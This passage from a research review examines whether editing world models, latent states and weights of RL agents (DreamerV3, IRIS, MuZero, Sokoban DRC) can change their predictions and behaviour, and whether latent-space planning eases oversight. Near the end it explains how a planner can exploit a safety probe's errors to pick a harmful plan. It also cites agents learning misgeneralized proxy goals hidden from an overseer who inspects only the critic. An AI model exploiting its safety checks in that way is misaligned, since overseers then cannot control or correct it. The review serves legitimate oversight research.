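3. **Let the model run on.** It gets the same actions as before and no new observations. An edit may change the next decoded image and then fade.
4. **Compare with a changed world.** Restore the simulator to the same moment, make the corresponding change there (for instance, move the ball), and apply the same actions.
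5. **Run controls.** Make no edit, then a random edit of the same length, then an edit aimed at a different object.

In step 4, it also helps to show the model an observation of the changed world and let it predict from there, as a second comparison. If that rollout is also wrong, the dynamics model is at fault, and even a perfect edit would fail.

The controls matter because many kinds of disturbance to a latent state can change the networks' predictions. If shifting the state along the "ball" direction changes the predictions, the networks are sensitive to that direction. To conclude that the direction encodes the ball's position for the networks, a researcher also needs to see the predicted ball move to the right place while the other objects stay where they were.

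### Shifting hidden states in two Atari models

Zhang ran part of such a test on IRIS and DIAMOND, two world models of Atari games. IRIS compresses each image into 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 512, and a transformer predicts the tokens that follow. DIAMOND generates images by diffusion, which turns random noise into an image in several steps. Neither model has a recurrent latent state like Dreamer's, so the results may not transfer to Dreamer.

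Zhang first trained probes on 10,000 frames from Breakout and 10,000 from Pong. The table gives the $R^2$ of linear probes in Breakout at the best layer of each model.

| Variable | IRIS | DIAMOND | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | 0.85 | 0.81 | −1.31 |
| Ball, vertical position | 0.58 | 0.57 | −0.48 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

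A linear probe can recover the paddle's position and the score from the raw pixels, so the near-perfect results for both are weak evidence about the models. The results for the ball's position are more informative, although the baselines for it are weak. Probes trained on shuffled labels had an $R^2$ of about −0.5, whereas always guessing the average would score about 0. These probes evidently overfitted, and the pixel probe may have failed on the ball because it overfitted too.

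In Pong, which has no bricks and fewer objects, linear probes recovered the ball's position with an $R^2$ of 0.97 from IRIS and 0.98 from DIAMOND. Probe accuracy also depended on the layer. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the ball in Breakout had an $R^2$ of −0.27, while a nonlinear probe had 0.91. In IRIS, a probe of the part that compresses the image already reached an $R^2$ of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and probing the transformer, which makes the predictions, improved this by only 0.02.

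Zhang then shifted hidden states along the probes' directions and used KL divergence to measure how much the next-token probabilities changed. The published results cover only the fifth layer of IRIS in Breakout. The divergence grew with the size of the shift, with a correlation of 0.97 for the paddle and for both coordinates of the ball. At the largest shift reported, it was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball. Changing a 50–50 prediction to 63–37 gives a divergence of about 0.033, and changing it to 53–47 gives about 0.002.

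Zhang concludes that IRIS uses these representations, but the correlation is weak evidence. For small shifts in any direction that affects the output, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift. A quantity that grows exactly with the square has a correlation of 0.97 with the size of the shift when the sizes are evenly spaced from zero, so shifts in a random direction could give the same result. Zhang reports no random-direction control for the edits and no test of whether the predicted ball or paddle moved to the intended position.

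Shifting the latent state along the paddle's direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as an equal shift along the ball's direction. Zhang suggests that the model relies more on the paddle's position. But the ball is smaller, so moving it should change fewer tokens even in a model that tracks it perfectly.

In another experiment, Zhang replaced whole tokens. Replacing the token for the image corner containing the score and some bricks raised the divergence above 1 and changed about half of the predicted tokens. IRIS clearly uses this token, but the token can encode many variables at once, so the experiment doesn't show which ones matter.

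### One edit to a model of two moving objects

Liu and Chen (2026) run a more complete test in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. In their environment, two discs move across a square arena and bounce off each other and the walls. A recurrent world model receives slightly noisy numerical values for the discs' positions and velocities and summarises them in a latent state of 192 numbers. This model is closer to Dreamer than IRIS or DIAMOND is, although its updates involve no random sampling.

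The aim was to change one velocity component of one disc by editing the latent state at step 7. Liu and Chen proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the model on 1,024 pairs of episodes. Both members of a pair were identical until step 7, when the observation in one of them showed a changed velocity. The difference between the two latent states shows how the model itself encodes the change.
2. From these differences, they computed the few directions that account for most of their squared length, using singular value decomposition. These directions form the columns of a matrix $U$.
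3. They fitted a linear formula that takes the discs' true positions and velocities and the desired change, and predicts how far to move along each direction. The results form a vector $c$.
4. In new episodes, they replaced $z$ with $z+Uc$ once, then let the model predict 12 steps without observations or further edits.

The method failed with one or two directions, and four was the smallest number tested that worked. This matches the number of velocity components the edits could change, two for each disc. But Liu and Chen do not give the individual directions a physical meaning, because any rotation of them within the same four-dimensional space would work equally well.

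They compared each rollout with the simulator's continuation from the changed state. An edit counted as successful if the changed velocity, the unchanged variables and the future path all stayed within set tolerances and the motion remained physically plausible. They then applied the procedure, without further changes, to three newly trained models, fitting new directions for each.

| Newly trained model | Success without collisions | Success with collisions |
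|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% |

Two of the three models met the criterion of 80% in both columns. Random edits of the same length did not meet it in any model, and edits aimed at the wrong disc or made at the wrong time also failed to produce the intended result.

The tolerances were fairly generous. In episodes without collisions, the edited velocity could miss its target by about 0.14 to 0.16 and still pass. The edits changed the velocity by 0.066, 0.132 or 0.264, so an unedited state could also pass for the two smaller changes. Much of the evidence for a specific effect therefore has to come from the largest change.

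Liu and Chen's attempt to edit positions shows why controls are necessary. They tried to shift a disc by up to 0.2, and the intended edits passed the rollout test in all three models they tried. Random edits and making no edit also passed, probably because the shifts were too small for the test to detect.

The velocity edits also worked when Liu and Chen changed both components of a disc's velocity at once, even though the directions and the formula came only from examples in which one component changed. The median success rate across three models was 90%, compared with 97% when the model received the changed observation itself.

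### Where the edit goes next

In a follow-up, *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu (2026) found that a velocity edit mostly leaves its original four-dimensional space almost at once. They subtracted the unedited rollout from the edited one at each step and measured how much of the difference still lay in that space. After one step, only 0.8–13.7% of the difference's squared length did, depending on the model. For a random vector, the average would be 4/192, or about 2%.

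The edit is still traceable, because the model's dynamics determine where it goes. The tool for following it is the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in the present state alters the next one. If $\delta_0$ is the edit and $J_k$ is the Jacobian at step $k$ of the unedited rollout, the difference after $k$ steps is approximately

$$\delta_k\approx J_{k-1}\cdots J_1J_0\,\delta_0.$$

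For example, take a model whose latent state has two numbers, $u$ and $v$, with the dynamics

$$F(u,v)=(u+v^2,\;0.5v),\qquad J=\begin{pmatrix}1&2v\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The unedited state starts at $(1,1)$, and the edit adds 0.1 to $v$.

| Step | Unedited state | Edited state | Actual difference | Difference predicted by the Jacobians | Share still along $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1.1) | (0, 0.1) | (0, 0.1) | 100% |
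| 1 | (2, 0.5) | (2.21, 0.55) | (0.21, 0.05) | (0.2, 0.05) | 5.4% |
| 2 | (2.25, 0.25) | (2.5125, 0.275) | (0.2625, 0.025) | (0.25, 0.025) | 0.9% |

At step 0, the Jacobian's right-hand column is $(2, 0.5)$, so an edit of 0.1 to $v$ becomes $(0.2, 0.05)$. At step 1, $v$ is 0.5, and the new Jacobian turns this into $(0.25, 0.025)$. The edit now lies mostly off the $v$ axis, but more than 99.9% of its squared length lies along the predicted direction. That direction also depends on the starting state. From $(1,-1)$, the same edit would become $(-0.2, 0.05)$ after one step, lowering $u$ instead of raising it.

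Chen and Liu did the same with all four directions in the 192-dimensional model. After one step, 87–97% of the edit's squared length lay in the space that the Jacobians predicted, and after 12 steps, 88–98% did. In a later test on nine other models, the medians were 91–99%.

If the dynamics were exactly linear, these percentages would be 100% by construction, because the edit starts inside the original four-dimensional space. They therefore show that the dynamics are close to linear for edits of this size, which makes the effects of the edits predictable, but they aren't evidence that the model keeps velocity in a separate subspace that moves over time.

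Chen and Liu also tested whether the predicted difference contains what the model needs to continue the changed future. At steps 1 to 10, they added the difference to the unedited state and let the model run on. The nine models' median scores ranged from 0.74 to 1.03, where 0 means no better than the unedited rollout and 1 means as good as the original edit.

The result also held for an LSTM, a different type of recurrent network, with a latent state of 384 numbers. The edit used six directions, and 94–99.7% of it lay in the predicted space. But Chen and Liu constructed this edit from the latent state that the LSTM computes when it sees the changed observation, so the experiment shows how an edit travels through an LSTM, not that anyone could find the edit without already having that state.

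### When can the same direction be reused?

A direction that correctly edits a latent state at one step may be wrong a few steps into a rollout. Suppose someone edits an object's velocity and wants to undo the edit three steps later. Moving the state back along the original direction would leave most of the edit in place and could introduce a new error. A probe fitted before the rollout could also miss the edit while the edit still affects the model's predictions.

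The same directions can work at several time steps without refitting. Liu and Chen used the directions and formula they had fitted at step 7 unchanged at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9, and two of the three models passed at each step. In every case, the model had just received a real observation, so the edit went into an encoded state. An edit's direction changes as the model carries it forward through unrolled states. Someone editing an unrolled state can carry the directions forward with the Jacobians, or fit new ones on unrolled states from the same depth.

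The Jacobian method is accurate only for small edits. In the two-number example, adding 1 to $v$ instead of 0.1 changes the next state by $(3, 0.5)$, but the Jacobian predicts $(2, 0.5)$. Chen and Liu tested this by using derivatives at the unedited state to predict the effect of a full edit on the next eight decoded steps. Across three models, the median error was 19–42% of the actual change without collisions and 62–116% with them, where predicting no effect would give an error of 100%.

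For smaller edits, derivatives can identify which directions matter without a probe or labels. Chen and Liu used derivatives to predict how strongly each of 52 directions would affect the next eight predicted steps, then shifted the latent state along each one by a tenth of the full edit's length. The predicted and actual rankings agreed almost perfectly, with median correlations above 0.999. High agreement was easier to achieve because some directions were chosen for having a very large predicted effect and others for having none.

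### How far do the two-object results carry over?

The two-disc environment is much simpler than most of Dreamer's tasks. It is deterministic, all the actions are zero, and the model receives velocities directly instead of inferring them from images. No policy acts on the edited state, so the experiments cannot show whether an agent would behave differently.

The edits also rely on information that an overseer may not have. Fitting them requires a simulator that can produce two episodes that differ in only one velocity, and using the formula requires the discs' true positions and velocities, even in new episodes.

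The training data may have made the model unusually easy to edit. Half of the episodes in each training batch contained a sudden velocity change like those the edits imitate. Liu and Chen also trained models only on ordinary episodes, and these usually predicted the right future when given an observation with a changed velocity. But the researchers did not try the latent edits on these models, so the edits might fail in a model trained without sudden velocity changes.

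### Edits in DreamerV3

*RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested edits on larger world models, including DreamerV3, in Crafter, CoinRun (a platform game with automatically generated levels) and a Cartpole task. The edits were meant to correct a rollout that had begun to drift from the real game. Each model made four predictions, received one edit during the fifth, and then ran for eight more steps on its own.

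They compared ten methods of computing an edit, including one based on probes and one adapted from Liu and Chen. Another method, LoReFT, learns a small set of directions and how far to shift the state along them. As a reference, they also replaced the edited part of the state with the values the model computes from the real observation. This requires knowing the right answer, so it shows how much a good edit to that part of the state could achieve.

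The table gives DreamerV3's gain over an unedited rollout, averaged over the eight steps after the edit. Gains are in percentage points on a measure of how well the predicted images match the real ones. The measure differs between tasks, so only values in the same column are comparable.

| Edit | Crafter | Cartpole | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on probes | +0.19 | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Adapted from Liu and Chen | −0.10 | +1.09 | +0.38 |
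| LoReFT | −0.12 | +3.22 | +0.30 |
| Reference (uses the real observation) | +1.24 | +0.92 | +1.20 |

Edits based on probes did almost nothing, even though Yao and colleagues had fitted the probes to the same image properties they used to score the edits. Liu and Chen's method helped somewhat in Cartpole, the simplest of the three environments, but not in Crafter. Many of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The reference edit improved later predictions in all nine combinations of the three world models and three tasks, and beat the best of the ten methods in eight. The exception was DreamerV3 on Cartpole, where LoReFT did better.

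The reference edit shows that useful corrections exist, so the difficulty is in computing them. Lack of data may be part of the reason, since Yao and colleagues fitted their edits on only 15 to 36 examples per task, compared with 1,024 pairs for each of Liu and Chen's models. In DreamerV3, Yao and colleagues also changed only the prediction of the stochastic part and left the deterministic memory $h_t$ unchanged, which may have limited the gains.

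The edit nevertheless reached the memory on the next step. Yao and colleagues reset individual parts of the state to their unedited values and found that the edit's lasting effect depended on this memory. As in the two-disc model, the edit persisted in a different place from where it was made.

The benefit of an edit can also shrink over later steps. In STORM, another world model in the study, the reference edit in CoinRun raised terrain prediction accuracy from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0% with the edit and 61.3% without it. Yao and colleagues therefore trained a version of LoReFT on the quality of the next four predictions as well. This improved the lasting effect on several tasks, most clearly for DIAMOND on Cartpole.

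None of these experiments edits MuZero's latent states. A similar test on MuZero would have to compare the rewards, values and policies predicted from the edited state with those for the changed situation. For a variable that affects none of these, such as the vase, even a perfect edit should leave every output unchanged. That result would show that the model doesn't use the variable, but the latent state could still record it.

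## Can an agent's behaviour be changed by editing its networks?

Editing an agent's networks can change its behaviour, but only if the edited part helps to choose the next action. Nearly every part of MuZero does this, but Dreamer's reward head and critic do not, so editing them has no effect on behaviour until the actor is retrained. The most thoroughly tested edits so far were made to agents with no explicit world model, whose plans researchers found in the activity of the policy network.

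### Where an edit takes effect

MuZero's search uses the value network at every new node, so editing that network can change the next move, but only if the change in value outweighs the policy prior. In the earlier example of a search node with two actions, A scored 1.0 and B scored 0.85, mainly because the policy prior gave A a probability of 80%. If B's average value stays at 0.6, an edit must lower A's by more than 0.15 for the search to select B. Lowering A's value from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces its score to 0.9, and the search still selects A. Lowering it by 0.3 instead reduces the score to 0.7, and the search selects B.

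But the move depends on many selections, and the effect of a small edit can add up over them. The table shows what happens if the two averages stay fixed until the actions have a combined 50 visits, the number of simulations MuZero runs per move in Atari. The last column uses a temperature of 0.25.

| Change to A's value | Next selection | Final visits to A and B | Probability that the agent takes A |
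|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 34 and 16 | 95% |
| −0.1 | A | 25 and 25 | 50% |
| −0.3 | B | 15 and 35 | 3% |

The smaller edit leaves the next selection unchanged but lowers the probability of choosing A from nearly 1 to one half. With 800 simulations, B would get about two-thirds of the visits without any edit, so the policy prior limits the effect of a change in values mainly when the search is small. An edit that changes only some of the states after A would also have less effect, because A's value is an average over every simulation that passes through it.

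Further training could weaken or strengthen the edit's effect. The value network would keep learning from real rewards and raise its estimate of A again, while the policy prior would learn to imitate the edited search and give B a higher probability.

A DreamerV3 agent's actor chooses actions from the latent state alone. The reward head and the critic influence the actor only through training on imagined rollouts. If a robot breaks vases and someone edits its reward head to penalise this, the robot will keep breaking them until its actor has trained on new rollouts. Shifting the latent state changes the actor's input, so it can change the next action.

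| Edited part | When it can affect MuZero | When it can affect DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder or latent state | Next search | Next action |
| Policy prior or actor | Next search | Next action |
| Reward prediction | Next search | After the actor trains again |
| Value network or critic | Next search | After the actor trains again |
| Dynamics model | Next search | Next action for the memory update, later for the prior |

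The last row differs within DreamerV3 because the agent updates its memory $h_t$ at every real step but uses its prior over the stochastic part only when it generates rollouts.

### When the world model keeps a skill and the actor loses it

A study of forgetting suggests that retraining the actor in imagination can fail to turn an edited reward into new behaviour, even when the world model predicts rewards well. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained DreamerV3-type agents on four small grid-world tasks, one after another. A buffer kept all earlier experience, so the world model continued to train on the old tasks and the actor could still practise them in imagination.

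In all three runs, the agents kept their skill on three of the tasks but lost much of it on SimpleCrossing, where they must find a way through walls. Their average returns on that task ended at 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25, below the pass mark of 0.6.

The reward head showed no measurable decline. Nijjer measured the difference between its predictions at steps where an agent had actually succeeded and its predictions at steps without reward. For SimpleCrossing, this difference at the end of training was 99%, 106% and 101% of its size just after the agents had learned the task. The difference was almost as large on recent episodes generated by the weakened actor, and the reward head did not predict rewards for that actor's failures. The world model also still correctly predicted when an episode should end.

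Nijjer includes the critic among the parts that retain what they learned, because its values for old tasks stayed high. This evidence is weaker because a critic is supposed to predict the current actor's returns. If the actor is failing at those tasks, high values may be overestimates.

Nijjer tested whether the world model contained enough information to restore the skill by freezing it and training only the actor, on rollouts that began in SimpleCrossing states. With Dreamer's usual reinforcement learning, none of the three agents recovered reliably within 20,000 updates. One reached 0.84 but fell back to 0.38. Another dropped to zero and also lost most of its skill on a different task. The third never got above 0.57.

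Nijjer also tried self-imitation, in which the current actor generates many rollouts, the reward and value heads rank them, and the actor learns to copy the actions in the best quarter. This raised all three agents above 0.75 within 7,500 updates, without new experience in the environment.

The ranking has to be designed carefully, because the model can continue a rollout after the task has ended. In a task with lava, 99.7% of rollouts reached an end within the 15-step horizon, and the original ranking also counted values from the meaningless states that followed. As a result, 10–38% of the rollouts that the actor copied led into the lava. The corrected ranking uses

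$$\text{score}=10\cdot\mathbf 1[R>0.3]+R+\gamma^{H}p_H V(s_H),\qquad R=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t p_t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the predicted reward, $p_t$ is the probability that the episode is still running at step $t$, and $V(s_H)$ is the critic's value for the last state. The first term is a bonus of 10 for any rollout whose rewards $R$ exceed 0.3. Suppose one rollout reaches the goal, with $R=0.7$, and ends there. Another wanders without reward to a state whose discounted value is 0.86. Without the bonus, the wandering rollout would rank higher. With it, the successful one wins by 10.7 to 0.86.

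Repeating this self-imitation throughout training largely prevented the loss. All three agents passed all four tasks, and all three agents in a longer series passed eight tasks. Copying recorded successes from the buffer also worked, but those agents averaged 0.68 on SimpleCrossing, compared with 0.82 for agents that copied imagined rollouts.

After a reward head is edited, self-imitation might therefore train the actor better than Dreamer's usual method. However, Nijjer restored old skills and did not edit any rewards. Self-imitation also needs the actor to produce the desired behaviour at least occasionally, and these three agents still scored 0.38 to 0.66 when their retraining began. It could not teach a robot to walk around the living room if the robot never did so in any rollout.

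Why reinforcement learning failed is unclear. Nijjer suggests that the actor may chase the critic's overestimates, among other untested explanations.

An edit can also become outdated if the world model keeps training. In a simpler experiment with two tasks and no old experience in the buffer, Nijjer froze the actor after the first task while the world model learned the second. The actor's return on the first task fell to between 0 and 0.07 because the meaning of the latent states it received had changed. Latent states also drifted in the four-task runs, where the buffer kept all past experience. Networks trained alongside the world model could adapt to this drift, but a fixed probe or a stored direction for state edits could not.

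The world model depends on that buffer to retain what it learned earlier. In *Knowledge Retention for Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents learned to move around one room after another, and ordinary sequential training erased almost everything the world model had learned about the first room. Nijjer's results are also limited to small grid worlds, with three runs per experiment and a single order of tasks.

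Parts of an agent can learn different goals even without any forgetting. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that one agent's actor and critic learned different proxy goals, which are goals that merely coincided with the reward during training. An overseer who inspected only the critic of such an agent would learn little about the actor's goal, and correcting only the critic would leave that goal in place.

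### Memory circuits in DreamerV3

Changing the parameters that determine the agent's actions can alter its behaviour directly, without training it on imagined trajectories. In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka (2025) searched a trained agent for the parameters that store and use memories. The agent's memory representations were sparse, and small subnetworks (circuits) were enough to control its goal-directed behaviour.

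Sobotka found circuits using a differentiable method that produces a binary mask marking each parameter as kept or removed. Some circuits retained the agent's full performance with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters. Sobotka then used the circuits to guide gradient-based edits to the agent's behaviour, and these edits succeeded 90% of the time on average.

This is the most direct evidence so far that a person can change what a Dreamer agent does by editing its networks, but an edit's side effects matter as well as its success rate. For example, an agent might have to remember a coloured light, then turn left at a junction if the light was red and right if it was blue or green. An edit is meant to make it turn left after blue. If the edit makes the agent turn left every time, it succeeds in all the blue episodes, and the side effect is visible only in the green episodes, where the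 agent should still turn right.

A circuit that is sufficient for a task may also differ from what the intact agent uses. Sobotka found that the masks could improve agents from earlier in training, before they had fully learned the task. Masking can therefore partly train a network as well as uncover a mechanism that already works. This makes it useful for changing an agent, but complicates any claim about how the agent originally remembered things.

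### The cheese vector and later attempts

A model-free agent learns a policy without a separate network for predicting the environment. Its activations feed directly into its choice of action, so editing them can immediately change its behaviour, as editing Dreamer's latent state can.

In 2023, Alex Turner and co-workers used this to steer an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes. They ran its network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

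$$v_{\text{cheese}}=a(\text{maze with cheese})-a(\text{maze without cheese}).$$

Subtracting this "cheese vector" from the activations at every step made the agent ignore the cheese. Turner also presented a vector that, when added, drew the agent to the top-right corner. The two vectors could be combined, and neither required retraining. The method resembles the one Liu and Chen later used for their two moving discs, since both compare pairs of situations that differ in only one respect.

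The cheese had always been in the top-right part of the maze during training, so the agent had already learned to go there. The top-right vector may have strengthened that existing tendency. Giving an agent a goal it has never pursued is a harder test.

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent?*, a later study using a more complex game, had less success editing activations. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters that played Craftax, an adventure game inspired by Minecraft. Linear probes on its activations predicted its current goals accurately, but so did probes on the raw observations, because the scene and the agent's inventory usually show what to do next. Adding the probes' directions to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

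Editing weights worked better. The study fine-tuned copies of the agent on other rewards, such as a reward for killing cows, then transplanted some of the changed weights into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01–1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to match the fine-tuned copy on the new objective. These proportions are in the same range as those of Sobotka's smallest circuits.

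However, finding those weights required first training an agent on the new objective, so the method does little to avoid retraining. Each set of weights also served only one goal, and the study found no general place to write in a chosen goal. In the study's interpretation, the transplanted weights act as reflexes rather than as part of long-term planning.

### Rewriting plans in Sokoban

The clearest edits to an agent's plans come from work on model-free agents that play Sokoban. Their recurrent network, DRC, has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, so researchers can look for plans about a square in that square's numbers.

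In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and co-workers also used their linear probes to rewrite the agent's plans. For a square at $(x,y)$, they changed its vector of 32 numbers, $g_{x,y}$, to

$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k,$$

where $w_k$ contains the probe's weights for a category $k$, such as "the agent will step here from the left" or "the agent will never step here".

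The researchers designed levels with a short and a long route, and the agent normally took the short one. To divert it, they proceeded as follows:

1. At every step, they added the "never" vector to squares on the short route.
2. They added the vector for the desired direction at the start of the long route, until the agent had made that move.
3. They counted the edit as successful only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route.

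In other levels, they did the same for a box's route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar length. The table shows the success rates over 200 levels of each kind.

| Edited layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
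| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results are informative because success required solving the level, which a merely confused agent would rarely do. In the published examples, the probes also showed a new plan along the long route after the edit.

The random vectors were surprisingly effective at changing the agent's route. Their success varied so much that in layer 3, at least one of the five sets must have worked more than half the time. Perhaps many kinds of disturbance on the short route make the agent avoid it and take the long route instead. The box results for layer 3 are better evidence that the content of the edit mattered, since random vectors succeeded in only 4.1% of those attempts.

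*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studied another DRC agent and found that its plans could be read without probes. A channel is one of the 32 numbers held for each square, taken across the whole board. In one channel, for example, a high activation on a square meant that the agent would later push a box to the right from there. The team labelled 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels.

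To check these labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what each group of channels carried over from the previous step, so the network could recompute the activations only from recent input. Erasing the path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels, to match the size of the other group, still lowered it by 41.3%.

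They then edited activations on 10,000 recorded moves and measured how often they could make the agent take a chosen alternative action.

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels that collect the next action for output | 99.7% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Directions from a box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Directions from an agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

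The channels behind the 99.7% result feed the network's output directly, so changing them is close to overriding the action. Success with the box-movement channels is better evidence about the plan. The agent-movement channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, which partly explains their lower score.

In both comparisons, the channels worked better than the probes. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this to the probes giving weight to channels that only correlate with the plan, the same weakness that Emneby and colleagues found in probes of transformers. Taufeeque and colleagues' scores are not directly comparable with those of Bush and colleagues, because changing one move is easier than redirecting a whole solution.

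Knowing how the network builds its plans also allowed more ambitious edits. DRC extends a path using kernels, small sets of weights that spread activation from one square to the next. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied these weights by 1.4 in an agent trained only on 10×10 boards. Longer paths then remained stable, and the agent solved a 40×40 level.

In another test, they built a level where a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Normally one plan suppresses the other, but both stayed active after the researchers set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero. The researchers had predicted this result from the weights, and it is more specific than predicting a drop in performance.

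### Have explicit world models been easier to edit?

So far, researchers have not shown that they can reliably change an agent's actions by inserting a chosen plan into its world model's predictions. The most detailed evidence of successful edits to plans comes from DRC, which has no explicit world model. Sobotka's 90% success rate suggests that people can also edit DreamerV3 reliably, but through small memory circuits rather than through its predictions of the future. Yao and colleagues edited DreamerV3's predicted states and found small, inconsistent effects, which they measured on rollouts rather than actions. Benfeghoul and colleagues improved DreamerV3's performance by adjusting $h_t$, but their edits reduced uncertainty and did not insert a plan chosen by a person.

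The agents in these studies differ in more than whether they have a world model, so the studies do not show that a world model makes editing harder. DRC keeps a separate set of numbers for each square, so a researcher can edit the plan for a square by changing the numbers there, whereas DreamerV3 condenses its memory into one vector. DRC also plays Sokoban, which has simple rules and obvious concepts to look for. A Dreamer-type agent with a memory laid out like the board might be just as easy to edit.

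DRC also learned parts of a transition model, although it was trained only for reward. Its kernels encode where a push will move a box, and negative activations stop paths at walls. The network combines this model with action selection, so an edit to the plan directly affects behaviour. DreamerV3's explicit model of the future is separate from its actor, which makes the model easier to locate but less useful to edit when trying to change behaviour.

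A separate world model can also help correct an agent. Nijjer could restore a skill without returning to the environment, because the frozen model supplied the practice situations and the predicted rewards. The same approach might change an agent's behaviour to match an edited reward, if the model's predictions were accurate enough for the new policy.

MuZero has a separate model, and editing it would affect behaviour immediately, but none of these studies edits a MuZero agent. Its policy prior and values contain overlapping information about which actions are good. Lowering an action's value may have little effect while the prior still favours it, and lowering its prior may have little effect if the search then finds that its value is high. An overseer might have to edit both to change a well-established choice.

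## Would planning in a latent space make an agent easier to oversee?

When an agent plans in a latent space, an overseer knows where to find the actions it considers, the states it predicts and the values it computes for them. Researchers have also found plans in agents without explicit search, but first they had to work out where the network stored them. The overseer of a latent-space planner still has to interpret the predicted states correctly and write an objective that rules out the harmful ones, and nobody has a general method for either.

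### LeCun's case for explicit planning

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who now chairs the company AMI Labs, argues that agents should plan with a world model, partly because this would make them easier to control. The original proposal, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), divides an agent into six modules:

- The perception module estimates the present state of the world.
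- The world model predicts the states that would follow from given actions.
- The cost module scores each state, with high costs for states the agent should avoid.
- The actor searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost.
- The short-term memory stores states and their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

The actor looks for a series of actions that minimises

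$$\sum_{k=1}^{H}C(z^k),\qquad z^k=g(z^{k-1},a_{k-1}),$$

where $z^0$ is the encoded state, $g$ is the dynamics model and $C$ is the cost. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the design assumes that every module is differentiable. The actor can therefore calculate how a small change to an action would affect the predicted cost, and adjust the action accordingly.

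The cost module has a fixed part, called the intrinsic cost, and a learned critic that estimates future intrinsic costs. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable, to prevent the agent from drifting towards bad behaviour.

If behaviour follows from the cost function, people can steer the agent by changing that function, without retraining the rest. In his slides, LeCun (2024) calls for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". He repeated the argument at an event in Seoul on October 12, 2026, saying that a system must be able "to predict the consequences of its own actions", since otherwise nobody can make sure it will act safely (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). According to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026, *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型*), he also said at the event that future goal-driven systems could check safety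 constraints before they act. He conceded that this is not simple, but called it a problem that engineering can solve.

How much of this applies to existing agents depends on their design.

| | MuZero | DreamerV3 | LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate actions | Actions in the search tree, with visit counts | None when acting | Sampled action sequences |
| Predicted states | Nodes of the tree | Only if someone generates a rollout | A rollout for each sequence |
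| Evaluation | Predicted rewards and values | Reward head and critic, unused when acting | Distance to the goal state |
| Changing the objective | Edit rewards and values, perhaps also the policy prior | Edit the reward head and retrain the actor | Supply another goal image |

LeWM comes closest to LeCun's design. Given a new goal image, it plans toward that goal from the next search on, whereas in MuZero the old objective is built into the rewards, the values and the policy prior. But a goal image describes only where a plan should end, so a picture of a parcel on a customer's doorstep does not rule out breaking a vase on the way.

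LeCun's design can also act without planning. Once the actor has found good actions by search, a policy network can learn to produce them directly. An overseer then has the same difficulty as with Dreamer, which does not use its forecasts when choosing an action.

### A cost can only penalise what the latent state contains

Suppose the designers of the delivery robot want it to spare the vase. Each step carries a penalty of 1, so the short route totals 2 and the long route 3, and the designers add a penalty of 5 for breaking the vase. With model A, which tracks the vase, the predicted total for the short route rises to 7, so the robot takes the long one. With model B, which always predicts an intact vase, the predicted total for the short route stays at 2, so the robot takes it and breaks the vase. An overseer who checks this plan beforehand finds a predicted vase penalty of zero.

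LeCun's approach to training should favour model A. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says a latent state should contain as much information about the input as possible, except what the model cannot predict. The ideal gas law is one such abstraction, since it predicts pressure without tracking individual molecules. The vase breaks predictably, so the model should keep the vase in its latent state.

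The risk is that the latent state will omit something very important because it is hard to predict, such as whether a child will run into the road. No cost function could then make the agent slow down for the child. LeCun also expects longer-range predictions to require more abstract states, which contain even less detail, so an overseer would have the least to check in the forecasts that reach furthest ahead.

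Even if the latent state contains information about the vase, the cost module needs a probe to tell from the vector whether the vase is broken. This probe has to work on unrolled states, where probes and decoders have been least reliable. The planner also searches for low-cost plans, so it can exploit the probe's errors. Suppose the probe misses 1% of the plans that would break the vase, and the planner considers 300 such plans. If the misses are independent, the chance that the probe misses at least one plan is $1-0.99^{300}\approx95\%$. The planner will prefer that plan if it otherwise has the lowest cost. A probe with 99% accuracy on recorded data may therefore be a poor safeguard.

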